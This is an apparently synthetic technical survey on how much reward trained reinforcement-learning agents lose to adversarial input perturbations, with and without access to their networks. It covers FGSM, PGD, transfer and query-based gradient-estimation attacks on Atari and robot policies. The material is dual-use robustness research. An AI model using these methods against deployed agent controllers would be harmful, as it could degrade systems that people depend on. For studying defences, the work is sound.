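# How Much Reward a Trained Agent Loses to Adversarial Perturbations With and Without Access to Its Model

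## What is measured and what the attacker can see

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. These agents play video games and control simulated robots and cars. Most are neural networks that take in an image or a list of sensor readings and output an action. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that small changes to the image, some invisible to a person, make trained agents play much worse. Such changes are usually called adversarial perturbations.

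The damage depends partly on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can read the agent's network can calculate which change to the image will shift its output most, while one who cannot must estimate that change or work it out on a substitute network. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) note in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that developers generally keep trained agents private to avoid easy attacks. How much protection this secrecy gives has to be measured.

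### Pong as a decision process

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, has all of these parts. The state holds the positions and speeds of the ball and the two paddles. The agent can move its paddle up, move it down or keep it still. It receives a reward of 1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 at every other step. The game ends when one side has 21 points, so the final score lies between −21 and 21.

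A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The target policy is the trained, fixed policy under attack. An agent that plays Pong from the screen observes only pictures of the state, and a single picture does not show which way the ball is moving. Huang, Papernot and colleagues therefore fed their networks the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey values between 0 and 1. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a 2024 survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues, distinguishes state from observation by using a partially observable Markov decision process. Many papers on attacks use $s$ for both.

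The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, which in Pong is the final score. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return instead, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a point won 60 steps from now counts for about 0.55 of a point. The attacker's objective often includes the same discount, but researchers commonly report undiscounted scores. Huang, Papernot and colleagues, for example, averaged the undiscounted return over ten games.

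The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. For example, if the ball is about to arrive just below the paddle, "down" might have a Q-value of 0.6 and "up" a Q-value of −0.5. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If an attacker makes "up" have the highest estimate in that one frame, the agent loses 1.1 in expected discounted return.

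### The attack as a formula

At each step, the environment is in a true state $s_t$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$, and the agent receives $s_t+\delta_t$ and uses it to choose an action. The reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state $s_t$. In Pong, for example, the attacker can alter the image of the ball but can't move the ball itself.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this arrangement into a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. For a perturbation limited to size $\epsilon$, the attacker's problem is

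$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\quad \|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon .$$

The minimum runs over all rules for choosing $\delta_t$ from the current state. The policy $\pi$ does not change, so from the attacker's side the agent is just another part of the environment. The attacker faces a decision process of its own, in which the perturbations are the actions and the agent's losses are the gains. Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst value the attacker can force satisfies

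$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\right],$$

and that applying the right-hand side again and again converges on the answer.

To solve this equation, an attacker needs the policy's response to perturbed observations, the transition rule and the rewards. The network's weights provide only the first of these. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, a 2024 paper on defences, therefore assumes a strong attacker with access to both the policy and the decision process. Even with this access, no attacker can search every perturbation of a Pong input, which has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values. Practical attacks approximate the minimum, so the true worst-case return may be lower than any expected return they achieve.

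The reward formulas in *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) include the perturbed state, but this seems to be only a difference in notation. Read literally, the formulas would let the attacker lower the score by altering the observation, whatever the agent did. However, the algorithm in *SEBA* takes its reward from the real environment after the agent has acted, and the attacker in the paper by He and colleagues perturbs only what the target policy receives.

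This report covers only attacks on an agent that has finished training. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by contrast, the attacker tampers with the rewards during training so that the agent learns to take actions the attacker has picked. This produces a different policy, whose poor score doesn't measure how much reward a fixed policy loses.

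### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is only meaningful with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. For example, the perturbation $\delta=(0.03,\,-0.04,\,0,\,0)$ changes two pixels of a four-pixel image. Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.04. Its L2 norm is its straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.07.

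An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel a little, while an L1 budget lets it concentrate the change on a few pixels. To compare the norms, Huang, Papernot and colleagues matched an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ with an L2 budget of $\epsilon\sqrt d$ and an L1 budget of $\epsilon d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a Pong input and $\epsilon=0.001$, the L2 budget is 0.168 and the L1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), makes a single step along the network's gradient. With an L1 budget, it drew a false ball below the real one in one Pong frame, and the agent missed.

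*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) does not follow that scaling. It illustrates its perturbations of Pong with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and an L2 budget of 2.4, whereas the scaling rule would pair 0.03 with an L2 budget of about 5 on an input of 28,224 values. Two attacks with an L2 budget in different papers can therefore differ greatly in strength, and comparing their losses requires knowing the norm, the scale of the pixel values and the size of the input.

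### Why a changed action is not yet a lost reward

A perturbed observation can reduce the agent's reward only by changing its actions, and many changed actions don't reduce it. When the ball in Pong is travelling towards the opponent, an agent that moves the paddle one step up instead of down has plenty of time to correct the mistake, so the Q-values of all the actions are nearly equal. Just before the ball arrives, the same mistake loses the point. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the main differences between attacking an agent and fooling an image classifier, where every wrong label is a success for the attacker.

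In 2017, Lin and colleagues exploited the difference by choosing when to attack. Their method, as Inkawhich and colleagues describe it, converts the Q-values in a state to probabilities and subtracts the smallest from the largest. The attacker perturbs the observation only when the result exceeds a threshold, meaning that the agent strongly prefers one action to another. According to Zhao and colleagues, this attacker reduced reward as much as one that perturbed every frame, while attacking a quarter as often.

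Theory also ties the two quantities together only loosely. Zhang and colleagues proved that the largest loss of value in any state is at most a constant $\alpha$ times the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause. They measure the shift by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The constant is

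$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R| .$$

The bound usefully guarantees that the agent loses nothing if no perturbation can change its action probabilities, but it does little to predict the size of a loss. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards no larger than 1 in magnitude, $\alpha$ is 19,802. The bound then permits a loss of up to 198 for a shift of 0.01 in the action probabilities, when two discounted returns can differ by at most 200.

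Some attacks aim to change the agent's actions and others to reduce its reward. A gradient attack uses the network's gradient to change the agent's action at the current step. It pushes the action probabilities as far as it can from their usual values, or towards an action the attacker has chosen. Schott and colleagues classify this goal as short-term divergence. A learned attacker is a second policy or network trained to minimise the target policy's return over the whole episode. It may leave most actions alone and disrupt only the few that decide a point. A paper that reports only how often an attack changed the agent's action therefore does not show how much reward the agent lost.

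### Relative and normalised loss

The plainest measure of harm is a difference between two averages for the same policy: the clean return, without an attack, and the attacked return. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) builds its defence on this difference. Points in Pong and points in another game are not the same currency, however, so comparisons across tasks need a fraction. Writing $J_0$ for the clean return, $J_A$ for the attacked return and $J_{\min}$ for a stated floor, such as the lowest possible score, the two common fractions are

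$$\text{relative loss}=\frac{J_0-J_A}{J_0},\qquad \text{normalised loss}=\frac{J_0-J_A}{J_0-J_{\min}} .$$

An attack that lowers a perfect Pong player's score from 21 to 0 causes a relative loss of 21/21, or 100%, even though the agent still wins as many points as it loses. The normalised loss, with a floor of −21, is 21/42, or 50%. If the agent loses every point, its score falls from 21 to −21, which gives a normalised loss of 100% and a relative loss of 200%.

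Relative loss is an even worse measure for weak players. An agent that falls from 3 to −3 also has a relative loss of 200%, though it has dropped only 6 points. Its normalised loss is 6/24, or 25%. Relative loss is undefined when the clean return is zero, and its sign flips when the clean return is negative.

In games whose lowest score is zero, the two fractions agree. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) reports that changing two pixels per frame took a DQN agent in the game Qbert from 10,000 points to 0, a loss of 100% by either measure. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) reports a normalised figure called "impact". For an attack that left a Pong agent with an average score of −20.8, the impact is 0.995, which matches a loss of 41.8 points out of a possible 42. The relative loss for the same attack would be 199%.

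Both fractions need to be read alongside the clean return, because a policy that loses little to an attack may still perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues construct a small environment of three states in which the best policy earns nothing once an attacker disguises the states as one another. A policy that acts at random there loses nothing to the attack, because it ignores its observations.

### Levels of access

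The terms for an attacker's level of access come from research on image classifiers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates white-box attacks, which use the model's weights and gradients, from attacks that transfer from a substitute model, attacks that query the model for its output probabilities, and attacks that query it only for its final decision. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that the last kind deserves study because a real system, such as an autonomous car, may reveal only its decision, which for a reinforcement-learning agent is its action.

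Attacks on an agent include cases that attacks on a classifier do not, because an attacker may be able to use the agent's environment without interacting with the agent. The table lists five levels of access, what an attacker can compute at each, and who has called it "black-box".

| What the attacker has | What it can compute | Called "black-box" by |
|---|---|---|
| The target policy's weights | Exact gradients of the network's output with respect to the observation; any number of private trials on a copy | Nobody: this is white-box access |
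| Queries that return scores (action probabilities or Q-values) | An estimate of the gradient from small test changes; an imitation of the policy fitted to its scores | Xiao and colleagues |
| Queries that return only actions | Whether a given perturbation changes the action; an imitation fitted to actions; a learned attacker, if rewards are also available | Huang, Jin and colleagues |
| The environment, and sometimes the training algorithm, but no queries | A surrogate policy, its gradients, and perturbations to transfer to the target, with no chance to test them on it first | Huang, Papernot and colleagues; He and colleagues |
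| Recordings of the agent at work | A model that predicts the agent's next action, and the gradients of that model | Zhao and colleagues |

"Black-box" has other uses too. Korkmaz applies it to simple changes in brightness, rotation or blur that require no information about the policy. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), which is about classifiers, defines a black-box attacker as one with query access only, but then lists transfer attacks as a main type of black-box attack. In the 2023 reward-poisoning work, the attacker does not know the learning algorithm or the environment. Inkawhich and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling their eavesdropping attackers "snooping" and stating whether each can read the agent's actions, its rewards, both or neither, in addition to the images.

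Two attempts to organize the terms are incomplete. Xiao and colleagues tabulate whether an attack needs the network's architecture, its weights or queries, but have no column for the environment, although they write that the transfer attack requires it. Zhao and colleagues tabulate weights, architecture, training algorithm and environment, but have no column for queries. An attacker with queries but no environment can do things that one with the environment but no queries cannot, and vice versa, so the levels in the table do not form a single ranking.

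The timing of the attacker's access also matters. According to Schott and colleagues, typical query attacks need hundreds to thousands of queries for each observation, and an attack that starts afresh at every frame must make that many each time. Huang, Jin and colleagues count queries made while preparing the attack separately from those made while carrying it out. Their own method needs many queries during preparation but none during the attack itself, so an attacker who once had a copy of the agent to experiment with could still use such a method after losing the copy.

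The access gap measures how much an attacker gains from reading the network. It is the attacked return under black-box access minus the attacked return under white-box access, so a positive gap means that full access did more harm. Suppose a white-box attack lowers a Pong agent's score from 21 to −21, and a black-box transfer attack with the same norm and budget lowers it from 21 to −7. The gap is 14 points, a third of the full range of scores.

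The measured gap can be negative, even though an optimal attacker can't do worse with extra information, since it could ignore it. The likely causes are chance variation between episodes and a white-box attack that was weak or aimed to change the agent's actions instead of reducing its reward. Differences in access to the environment can also distort the comparison. The white-box attacker of He and colleagues knows the environment as well as the network, while the definition that Huang, Papernot and colleagues use covers only the network's architecture and weights. If a learned attacker practises in the environment and a gradient attack does not, the gap between them combines the effect of knowing the weights with the effect of practice. A gap of zero may mean only that both attacks drove the agent to the minimum score of −21 at a large budget, in which case only smaller budgets can separate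 them.

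## Gradient attacks and their transfer on four Atari games

In 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues became the first to compare attacks with and without access to a trained agent's network. They computed perturbations with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, using either the target policy or surrogate policies they had trained separately for the same game. The agents they attacked are now old, but later studies of transfer follow the same basic design.

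### How FGSM works

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for image classifiers, starting from a linear function. Suppose a function multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so that $g(x)=w^\top x$. A perturbation $\eta$ then changes the output by $w^\top\eta$. If no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the output rises most when the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$:

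$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad w^\top\eta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n .$$

Here $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A Pong input has 28,224 values, so a budget of 0.001 moves the output by about $28m$. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the output would typically move by about $0.17m$, assuming weights of similar size.

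A neural network is not linear, but near any given input a linear function approximates it. The gradient of a cost function $J$ then takes the place of the weights, which gives

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for its output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the approximation works well because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

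Huang and colleagues extended the formula to two more norms. The table shows all three versions applied to an input of four values, with a gradient of $(4,-2,1,-1)$ and $\epsilon=0.01$.

| Norm | Rule | Perturbation | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Move every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign | (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) | 0.080 |
| L2 | Follow the gradient for a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$ | (0.017, −0.009, 0.004, −0.004) | 0.094 |
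| L1 | Spend a total of $\epsilon d$ on the values with the largest gradients, moving each as far as it can go | (0.04, 0, 0, 0) | 0.160 |

The L1 attack does the most harm because its limit is the loosest. Any perturbation that satisfies the L-infinity limit also satisfies the matching L2 and L1 limits, but the reverse is not true. An optimal L1 attack therefore does at least as much harm as an optimal L-infinity attack at the same $\epsilon$.

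### A cost function for agents

For an image classifier, the loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label. A game has no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy plays well and treated its preferred action $a^*$ as correct. Their loss function is the cross-entropy, $J=-\log\pi(a^*\mid x)$, which rises as the preferred action becomes less probable.

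Two of their three training algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), produce policies that output action probabilities, so the formula applies directly. A tiny change to the image almost never alters a DQN's choice of action, however, so the probability of the chosen action stays at 1 and the gradient is zero. To obtain a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

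$$y_a=\frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}} .$$

For example, if "down", "stay" and "up" in Pong have Q-values of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The gradient of the cost is then

$$\nabla_x J=-0.50\,\nabla_x Q_{\text{down}}+0.33\,\nabla_x Q_{\text{stay}}+0.17\,\nabla_x Q_{\text{up}} .$$

Following the gradient lowers the estimate for "down" and raises the estimates for the other two actions. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

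In this example the attack gives more weight to "stay" than to "up", although "up" would reduce the agent's reward more. An attack by Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) instead raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, as Korkmaz (2021) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*.

### Many small steps instead of one

FGSM uses the gradient at the original observation, which may point the wrong way by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

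$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^k,y)\big)\Big).$$

If a value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns it to the edge of the permitted range. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents that learn a model of their environment, uses ten steps of size $\alpha=\epsilon/10$. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout ends at the value FGSM would have given it, and one whose gradient changes sign after five steps returns to its original value.

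*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes FGSM as the one-step version of this procedure and PGD as the more powerful attack. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Huang and colleagues accepted, for exploratory research, that a method requiring little computation might succeed less often. Their white-box results are therefore a lower bound on the harm possible with full access. PGD with the same cost function doesn't give the worst case either, because it still targets the current action rather than the return.

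### The experiment

Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and training algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept the policies that scored within 80% of the best over the last ten training iterations, up to three.

Besides the attack with full access, Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of transfer. In transfer between policies, the attacker knows the environment, the network's architecture, and the training algorithm and its settings, but not the random starting weights. In transfer between algorithms, the attacker also doesn't know the training algorithm or its settings. Neither attacker queries the target policy. They tried every pairing of surrogate and target, which gives up to six pairs for one game and one algorithm. Only one A3C policy for Seaquest met their standard,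 so they could not test transfer between policies for that combination.

With full access to the model, FGSM significantly reduced the return in every game and for every training algorithm. In many cases, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 lowered it by 50% or more. Huang and colleagues do not define this percentage. If it is relative to the original return, a Pong agent that normally scores 21 would still win by an average of 10.5 points after a 50% loss, a normalised loss of 25%.

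DQN policies lost the most reward, especially to L-infinity perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This may be due to differences in training length or action selection rather than the learning algorithm itself. The TRPO and A3C policies each trained for 200 million steps, but Huang and colleagues report only that DQN training took two days. A DQN also switches actions as soon as another Q-value becomes the highest, while a policy that samples its actions would switch only some of the time.

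Attacks with full access to the agent's model did the most damage, those computed on surrogates trained with the same algorithm did less, and those computed on surrogates trained with a different algorithm did the least. Attacks transferred between algorithms still significantly reduced the return in most games, particularly at larger budgets. Huang and colleagues plotted the returns and described this order in words, but did not state how large the differences were. A later section gives figures from 2026 for FGSM with and without access to the model.

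With the L1 attack, however, perturbations from a surrogate trained with another algorithm did nearly as much harm as those computed with full access in most combinations of game and algorithm. One possible reason is that L1 attacks caused the largest losses, and there is no gap when both attacks reduce the agent to the lowest possible score. Another is that the pixels with the largest gradients may show the same objects, such as the ball in Pong, whichever algorithm trained the policy.

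### What an attacker would need in practice

An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of that gap and disappears in rounding. Huang and colleagues note that the attacked inputs are identical to the originals in 8-bit form. To make so small a change, the attacker must alter the numbers after the computer has encoded the image and before they reach the network.

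An attacker with that much control over the agent's software could probably also read the weights or replace the agent's actions. The results at 0.001 are good evidence that the networks are extremely sensitive, but little evidence of how well secrecy protects a real system. Someone who could alter only the 8-bit screen image would need a perturbation budget about four times as large. This objection doesn't apply to the L1 attack, which changes a few pixels by amounts large enough to survive rounding.

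The result is also limited to the best policies, at most three for each game and algorithm. Choosing them made sense because FGSM treats the policy's preferred action as correct, so it needs a competent target. But three policies are too few to show much about how losses vary between training runs, and the result doesn't cover mediocre agents. The selection may also make transfer look easier than it is, since two policies that both play well probably respond to the same things on the screen. All three training algorithms used the same network architecture, so even the attacker that did not know the algorithm had a surrogate with the right architecture.

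### Why separately trained policies might share weaknesses

Huang and colleagues had reason to doubt that attacks would transfer between agents. Classifiers usually learn from a fixed set of images, but an agent's actions determine which situations it learns from. Two agents that start with different weights could therefore learn to play the same game in very different ways.

Under the linear approximation, a transfer attack can work even if the surrogate's gradient is only slightly similar to the target's. Suppose the two gradients have the same sign for a fraction $p$ of the input values, and that all the values matter about equally. Perturbing the values where the signs agree raises the target's cost, and perturbing the others lowers it, so the attack achieves a share $2p-1$ of the effect it would have with full access. If the signs agree for 60% of the values, this share is 20%, and an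 attacker could make up the difference with five times the budget. That fits the finding that transfer did more harm at larger budgets.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the gradients of different networks agree because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they computed perturbations of handwritten digits on a deep network and gave the altered images to two simpler models, one linear and one strongly nonlinear. When the deep network and the linear model both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the nonlinear model, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

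*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to patterns in images that help a classifier predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that exploits them in one classifier also works on another. This account is compatible with the linear one, since one would expect networks that rely on the same patterns to have similar weights.

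Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested transfer between two DQNs on Pong. They trained the second network, which had a similar architecture, on the recorded experience of the first. They then perturbed 100 random observations from that record to make the first network prefer a different action, using FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes the input values that most affect the chosen output. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected the second network. This rate measures changes in the network's outputs, not in the return. The setup was also more favourable to transfer than that of Huang and colleagues, whose surrogates had gathered their own experience.

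Behzadan and Munir did measure reward in another experiment, but there the attacker interfered while the agent was still learning. The attacker trained one policy to lose at Pong and trained a replica of the target by observing the target play. It then used JSMA on the replica to find perturbations that would make the losing policy's action look best. The target's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent and stayed there. This shows that an attacker can use a replica when it has no access to the target's weights, but the experiment did not measure how much reward a fully trained policy would lose.

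### Perturbations that carry over from one game to another

Korkmaz tested whether weaknesses are shared more widely, between different moments of a game and between games. Korkmaz first defined a direction in input space as highly sensitive if a small step along it greatly reduces the return, while a step of the same length in a random direction hardly affects it.

A linear policy shows why such directions exist. It scores each action $a$ by $w_a^\top s$ and takes the action with the highest score. Adding a multiple of $w_b$ to the observation $s$ raises the score of action $b$ more than any other, if the weight vectors are not too similar. With a large enough multiple, the agent takes action $b$ in every state, and the return falls sharply if $b$ is a bad action in many states. When the input has thousands of values, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every weight vector, so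 adding it changes the scores very little.

Korkmaz trained agents with double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on six Atari games. In one setting, the attacker computed a new perturbation for every state. In the others, it computed a perturbation for a single random state and added it to every observation in a different episode of the same game or in a different game. Within each game, all perturbations had the same L2 length, which was short enough that random noise of that length did little harm. The table gives the normalised loss over ten episodes for perturbations computed with elastic-net regularisation, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels.

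| Game | New perturbation for each state | One perturbation from the same game | One perturbation from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

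In five of the six games, a single fixed perturbation did more harm than one tailored to each state. In JamesBond, the fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, whereas the tailored ones caused a different wrong action each time. In CrazyClimber, the fixed perturbation left the agent stuck in a position where almost any other action would have freed it. A tailored attack can reduce reward less, despite using more information about the current state, because it is designed only to change the action.

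Transfer between games depended heavily on how Korkmaz computed the perturbation. With the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change in L2 norm that alters the action, perturbations from another game caused losses of 0.022 in BankHeist, 0.036 in CrazyClimber and 0.017 in TimePilot. Random noise caused larger losses in all three. Concentrated perturbations transferred better in four of the six games, consistent with the L1 exception that Huang and colleagues found.

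Korkmaz also varied the agent under attack. In Pong, a perturbation computed on one variant of the double DQN architecture caused a loss of 1.0 in each of the three other variants. Perturbations computed on an ordinary agent for the same game also harmed agents trained to resist perturbations with the 2020 method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, causing losses of 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner. A perturbation from CrazyClimber caused a loss of 0.546 in the resistant RoadRunner agent, which was larger than the loss caused by the perturbation from RoadRunner.

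Korkmaz concluded that the sensitive directions are properties of the games, not of particular agents or training algorithms. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these directions as evidence that trained policies have an approximately linear structure. The data do not fully support the first conclusion, because every agent in the study was related to DQN and, with one of the two methods, transfer between games failed in half of the games. The experiments do show that an attacker may not need a surrogate trained on the target's game.

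### Transfer between other kinds of agent

Later studies found that attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared policies for simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, 98% of the adversarial states found for a policy trained with the PPO algorithm also worked against one trained with A2C, but only 13% transferred in the opposite direction. An average over all pairs of surrogates and targets, such as one drawn from the results of Huang and colleagues, can hide differences of this size. These percentages measure how many adversarial states transferred, not how much reward the policies lost.

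An attacker can use many surrogates to avoid depending on a single one. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, Pan, Cao and colleagues trained an attack network for two simulated robots against surrogates that varied in physics, available actions, reward function, training algorithm and network. On target policies not used in its training, the attack network sometimes did more harm than white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD. This negative access gap doesn't mean that access to the weights is useless, because the attack network was trained to reduce the return and the gradient attacks were not.

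Transfer was hardest when the surrogates and the target had learned from different reward functions. Pan and colleagues think this is because a different reward amounts to a different task. Their finding fits the idea that policies share weaknesses because they learned similar behaviour, but it is hard to reconcile with Korkmaz's finding that attacks transfer between games. The inputs may explain part of the disagreement, since Atari agents all process screen images with similar networks, but neither study tests this.

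*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) examined robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations rather than maximize reward. The attacker computed one perturbation for all observations and tried it on policies trained with other algorithms. These transferred attacks generally did less harm than attacks within the same algorithm, as in the Atari experiment, but usually more than random perturbations. Their advantage over random perturbations was larger on harder tasks. On the two harder tasks, one algorithm, IBC, seemed to resist transferred attacks mainly because it performed poorly even without an attack.

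The 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Tan and colleagues includes a transfer test on four agents of the Dreamer family, which plan with a learned model of their environment. The agents had to move a simulated arm to a target. The researchers computed perturbations on one agent with a multi-step version of FGSM and applied them to the other three, using L-infinity budgets of up to 0.16. They report a "Transfer Drop", calculated by dividing the average score across the budgets by the maximum of 1,000 and subtracting the result from 1. Perturbations computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE gave drops of about 0.76 to 0.77, and those computed on the original Dreamer about 0.55 to 0.56.

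The choice of surrogate thus mattered a great deal, even among agents with the same basic design and training budget. However, the transfer test leaves out the result of attacking each agent with its own perturbations, so it can't be used to calculate an access gap. The Transfer Drop also counts any points that an agent fails to score without an attack, so an agent with a clean score of 900 would have a drop of 0.1 under a perturbation that did nothing.

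## Estimating the gradient by querying the agent

A transfer attack works only as well as the surrogate's gradient matches the target's. An attacker who can query the target policy can instead estimate the target's own gradient. Xiao and colleagues tested this approach in 2019 and published a revised version in 2022 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They assumed the attacker can submit any observation and see what the network outputs. An attacker could have this access if a company ships customers a copy of the agent that they can run, or offers the agent as an online service.

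### Two queries for every input value

The attacker queries the agent on the current observation and picks the action with the lowest Q-value as the target. It defines a loss $L$ that falls as the agent's output gets closer to the target. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, $L$ is the cross-entropy between its action probabilities and the target. If the agent outputs continuous values such as motor forces, $L$ is the squared distance between its action and the target.

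To estimate the gradient, the attacker raises one input value by a small amount $\delta$, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{L(s+\delta e_i)-L(s-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. If $\delta=0.01$ and the loss is 0.713 when a pixel is raised and 0.705 when it is lowered, the estimated gradient is 0.4, so darkening the pixel pushes the agent towards the bad action. The attacker repeats this for every input value, then uses the estimate as FGSM would use the true gradient.

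An Atari input of 84 by 84 by 4 has 28,224 values, so estimating one gradient at two queries per value takes 56,448 queries. Xiao and colleagues report 14,112, which is 84 × 84 × 2. That number counts each pixel position once, although their Atari networks take four input channels and their driving network takes twelve. It would be correct if the attacker changed all channels of a pixel together, but they do not say whether it did.

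When the input is small, the number of queries hardly matters. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) applied the same method to an agent that manages a delivery vehicle's energy use from a short list of readings, and described the burden as insignificant. The standard versions of the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper supply 17 and 11 readings, so estimating one gradient takes 34 queries for HalfCheetah and 22 for Hopper.

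The method needs scores as well as actions. As with FGSM, a DQN's chosen action alone would give a gradient of zero nearly everywhere. Continuous actions do change slightly with the input, but the attacker still needs Q-values to identify the worst action. In DDPG, the algorithm that trained the two robots, a separate "critic" network produces the Q-values. The agent no longer needs the critic after training, so a company would have little reason to ship it.

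### Looking for large gradients near other large gradients

Image networks process their input in patches, and Xiao and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie close together. They illustrated this with a photograph and an image classifier rather than with an agent. Their adaptive sampling method exploits the pattern as follows:

1. Choose some input values at random and estimate the gradient for each with two queries.
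2. Keep the values whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold $\theta$.
3. Estimate the gradient for the neighbours of those values, skipping any that already have an estimate.
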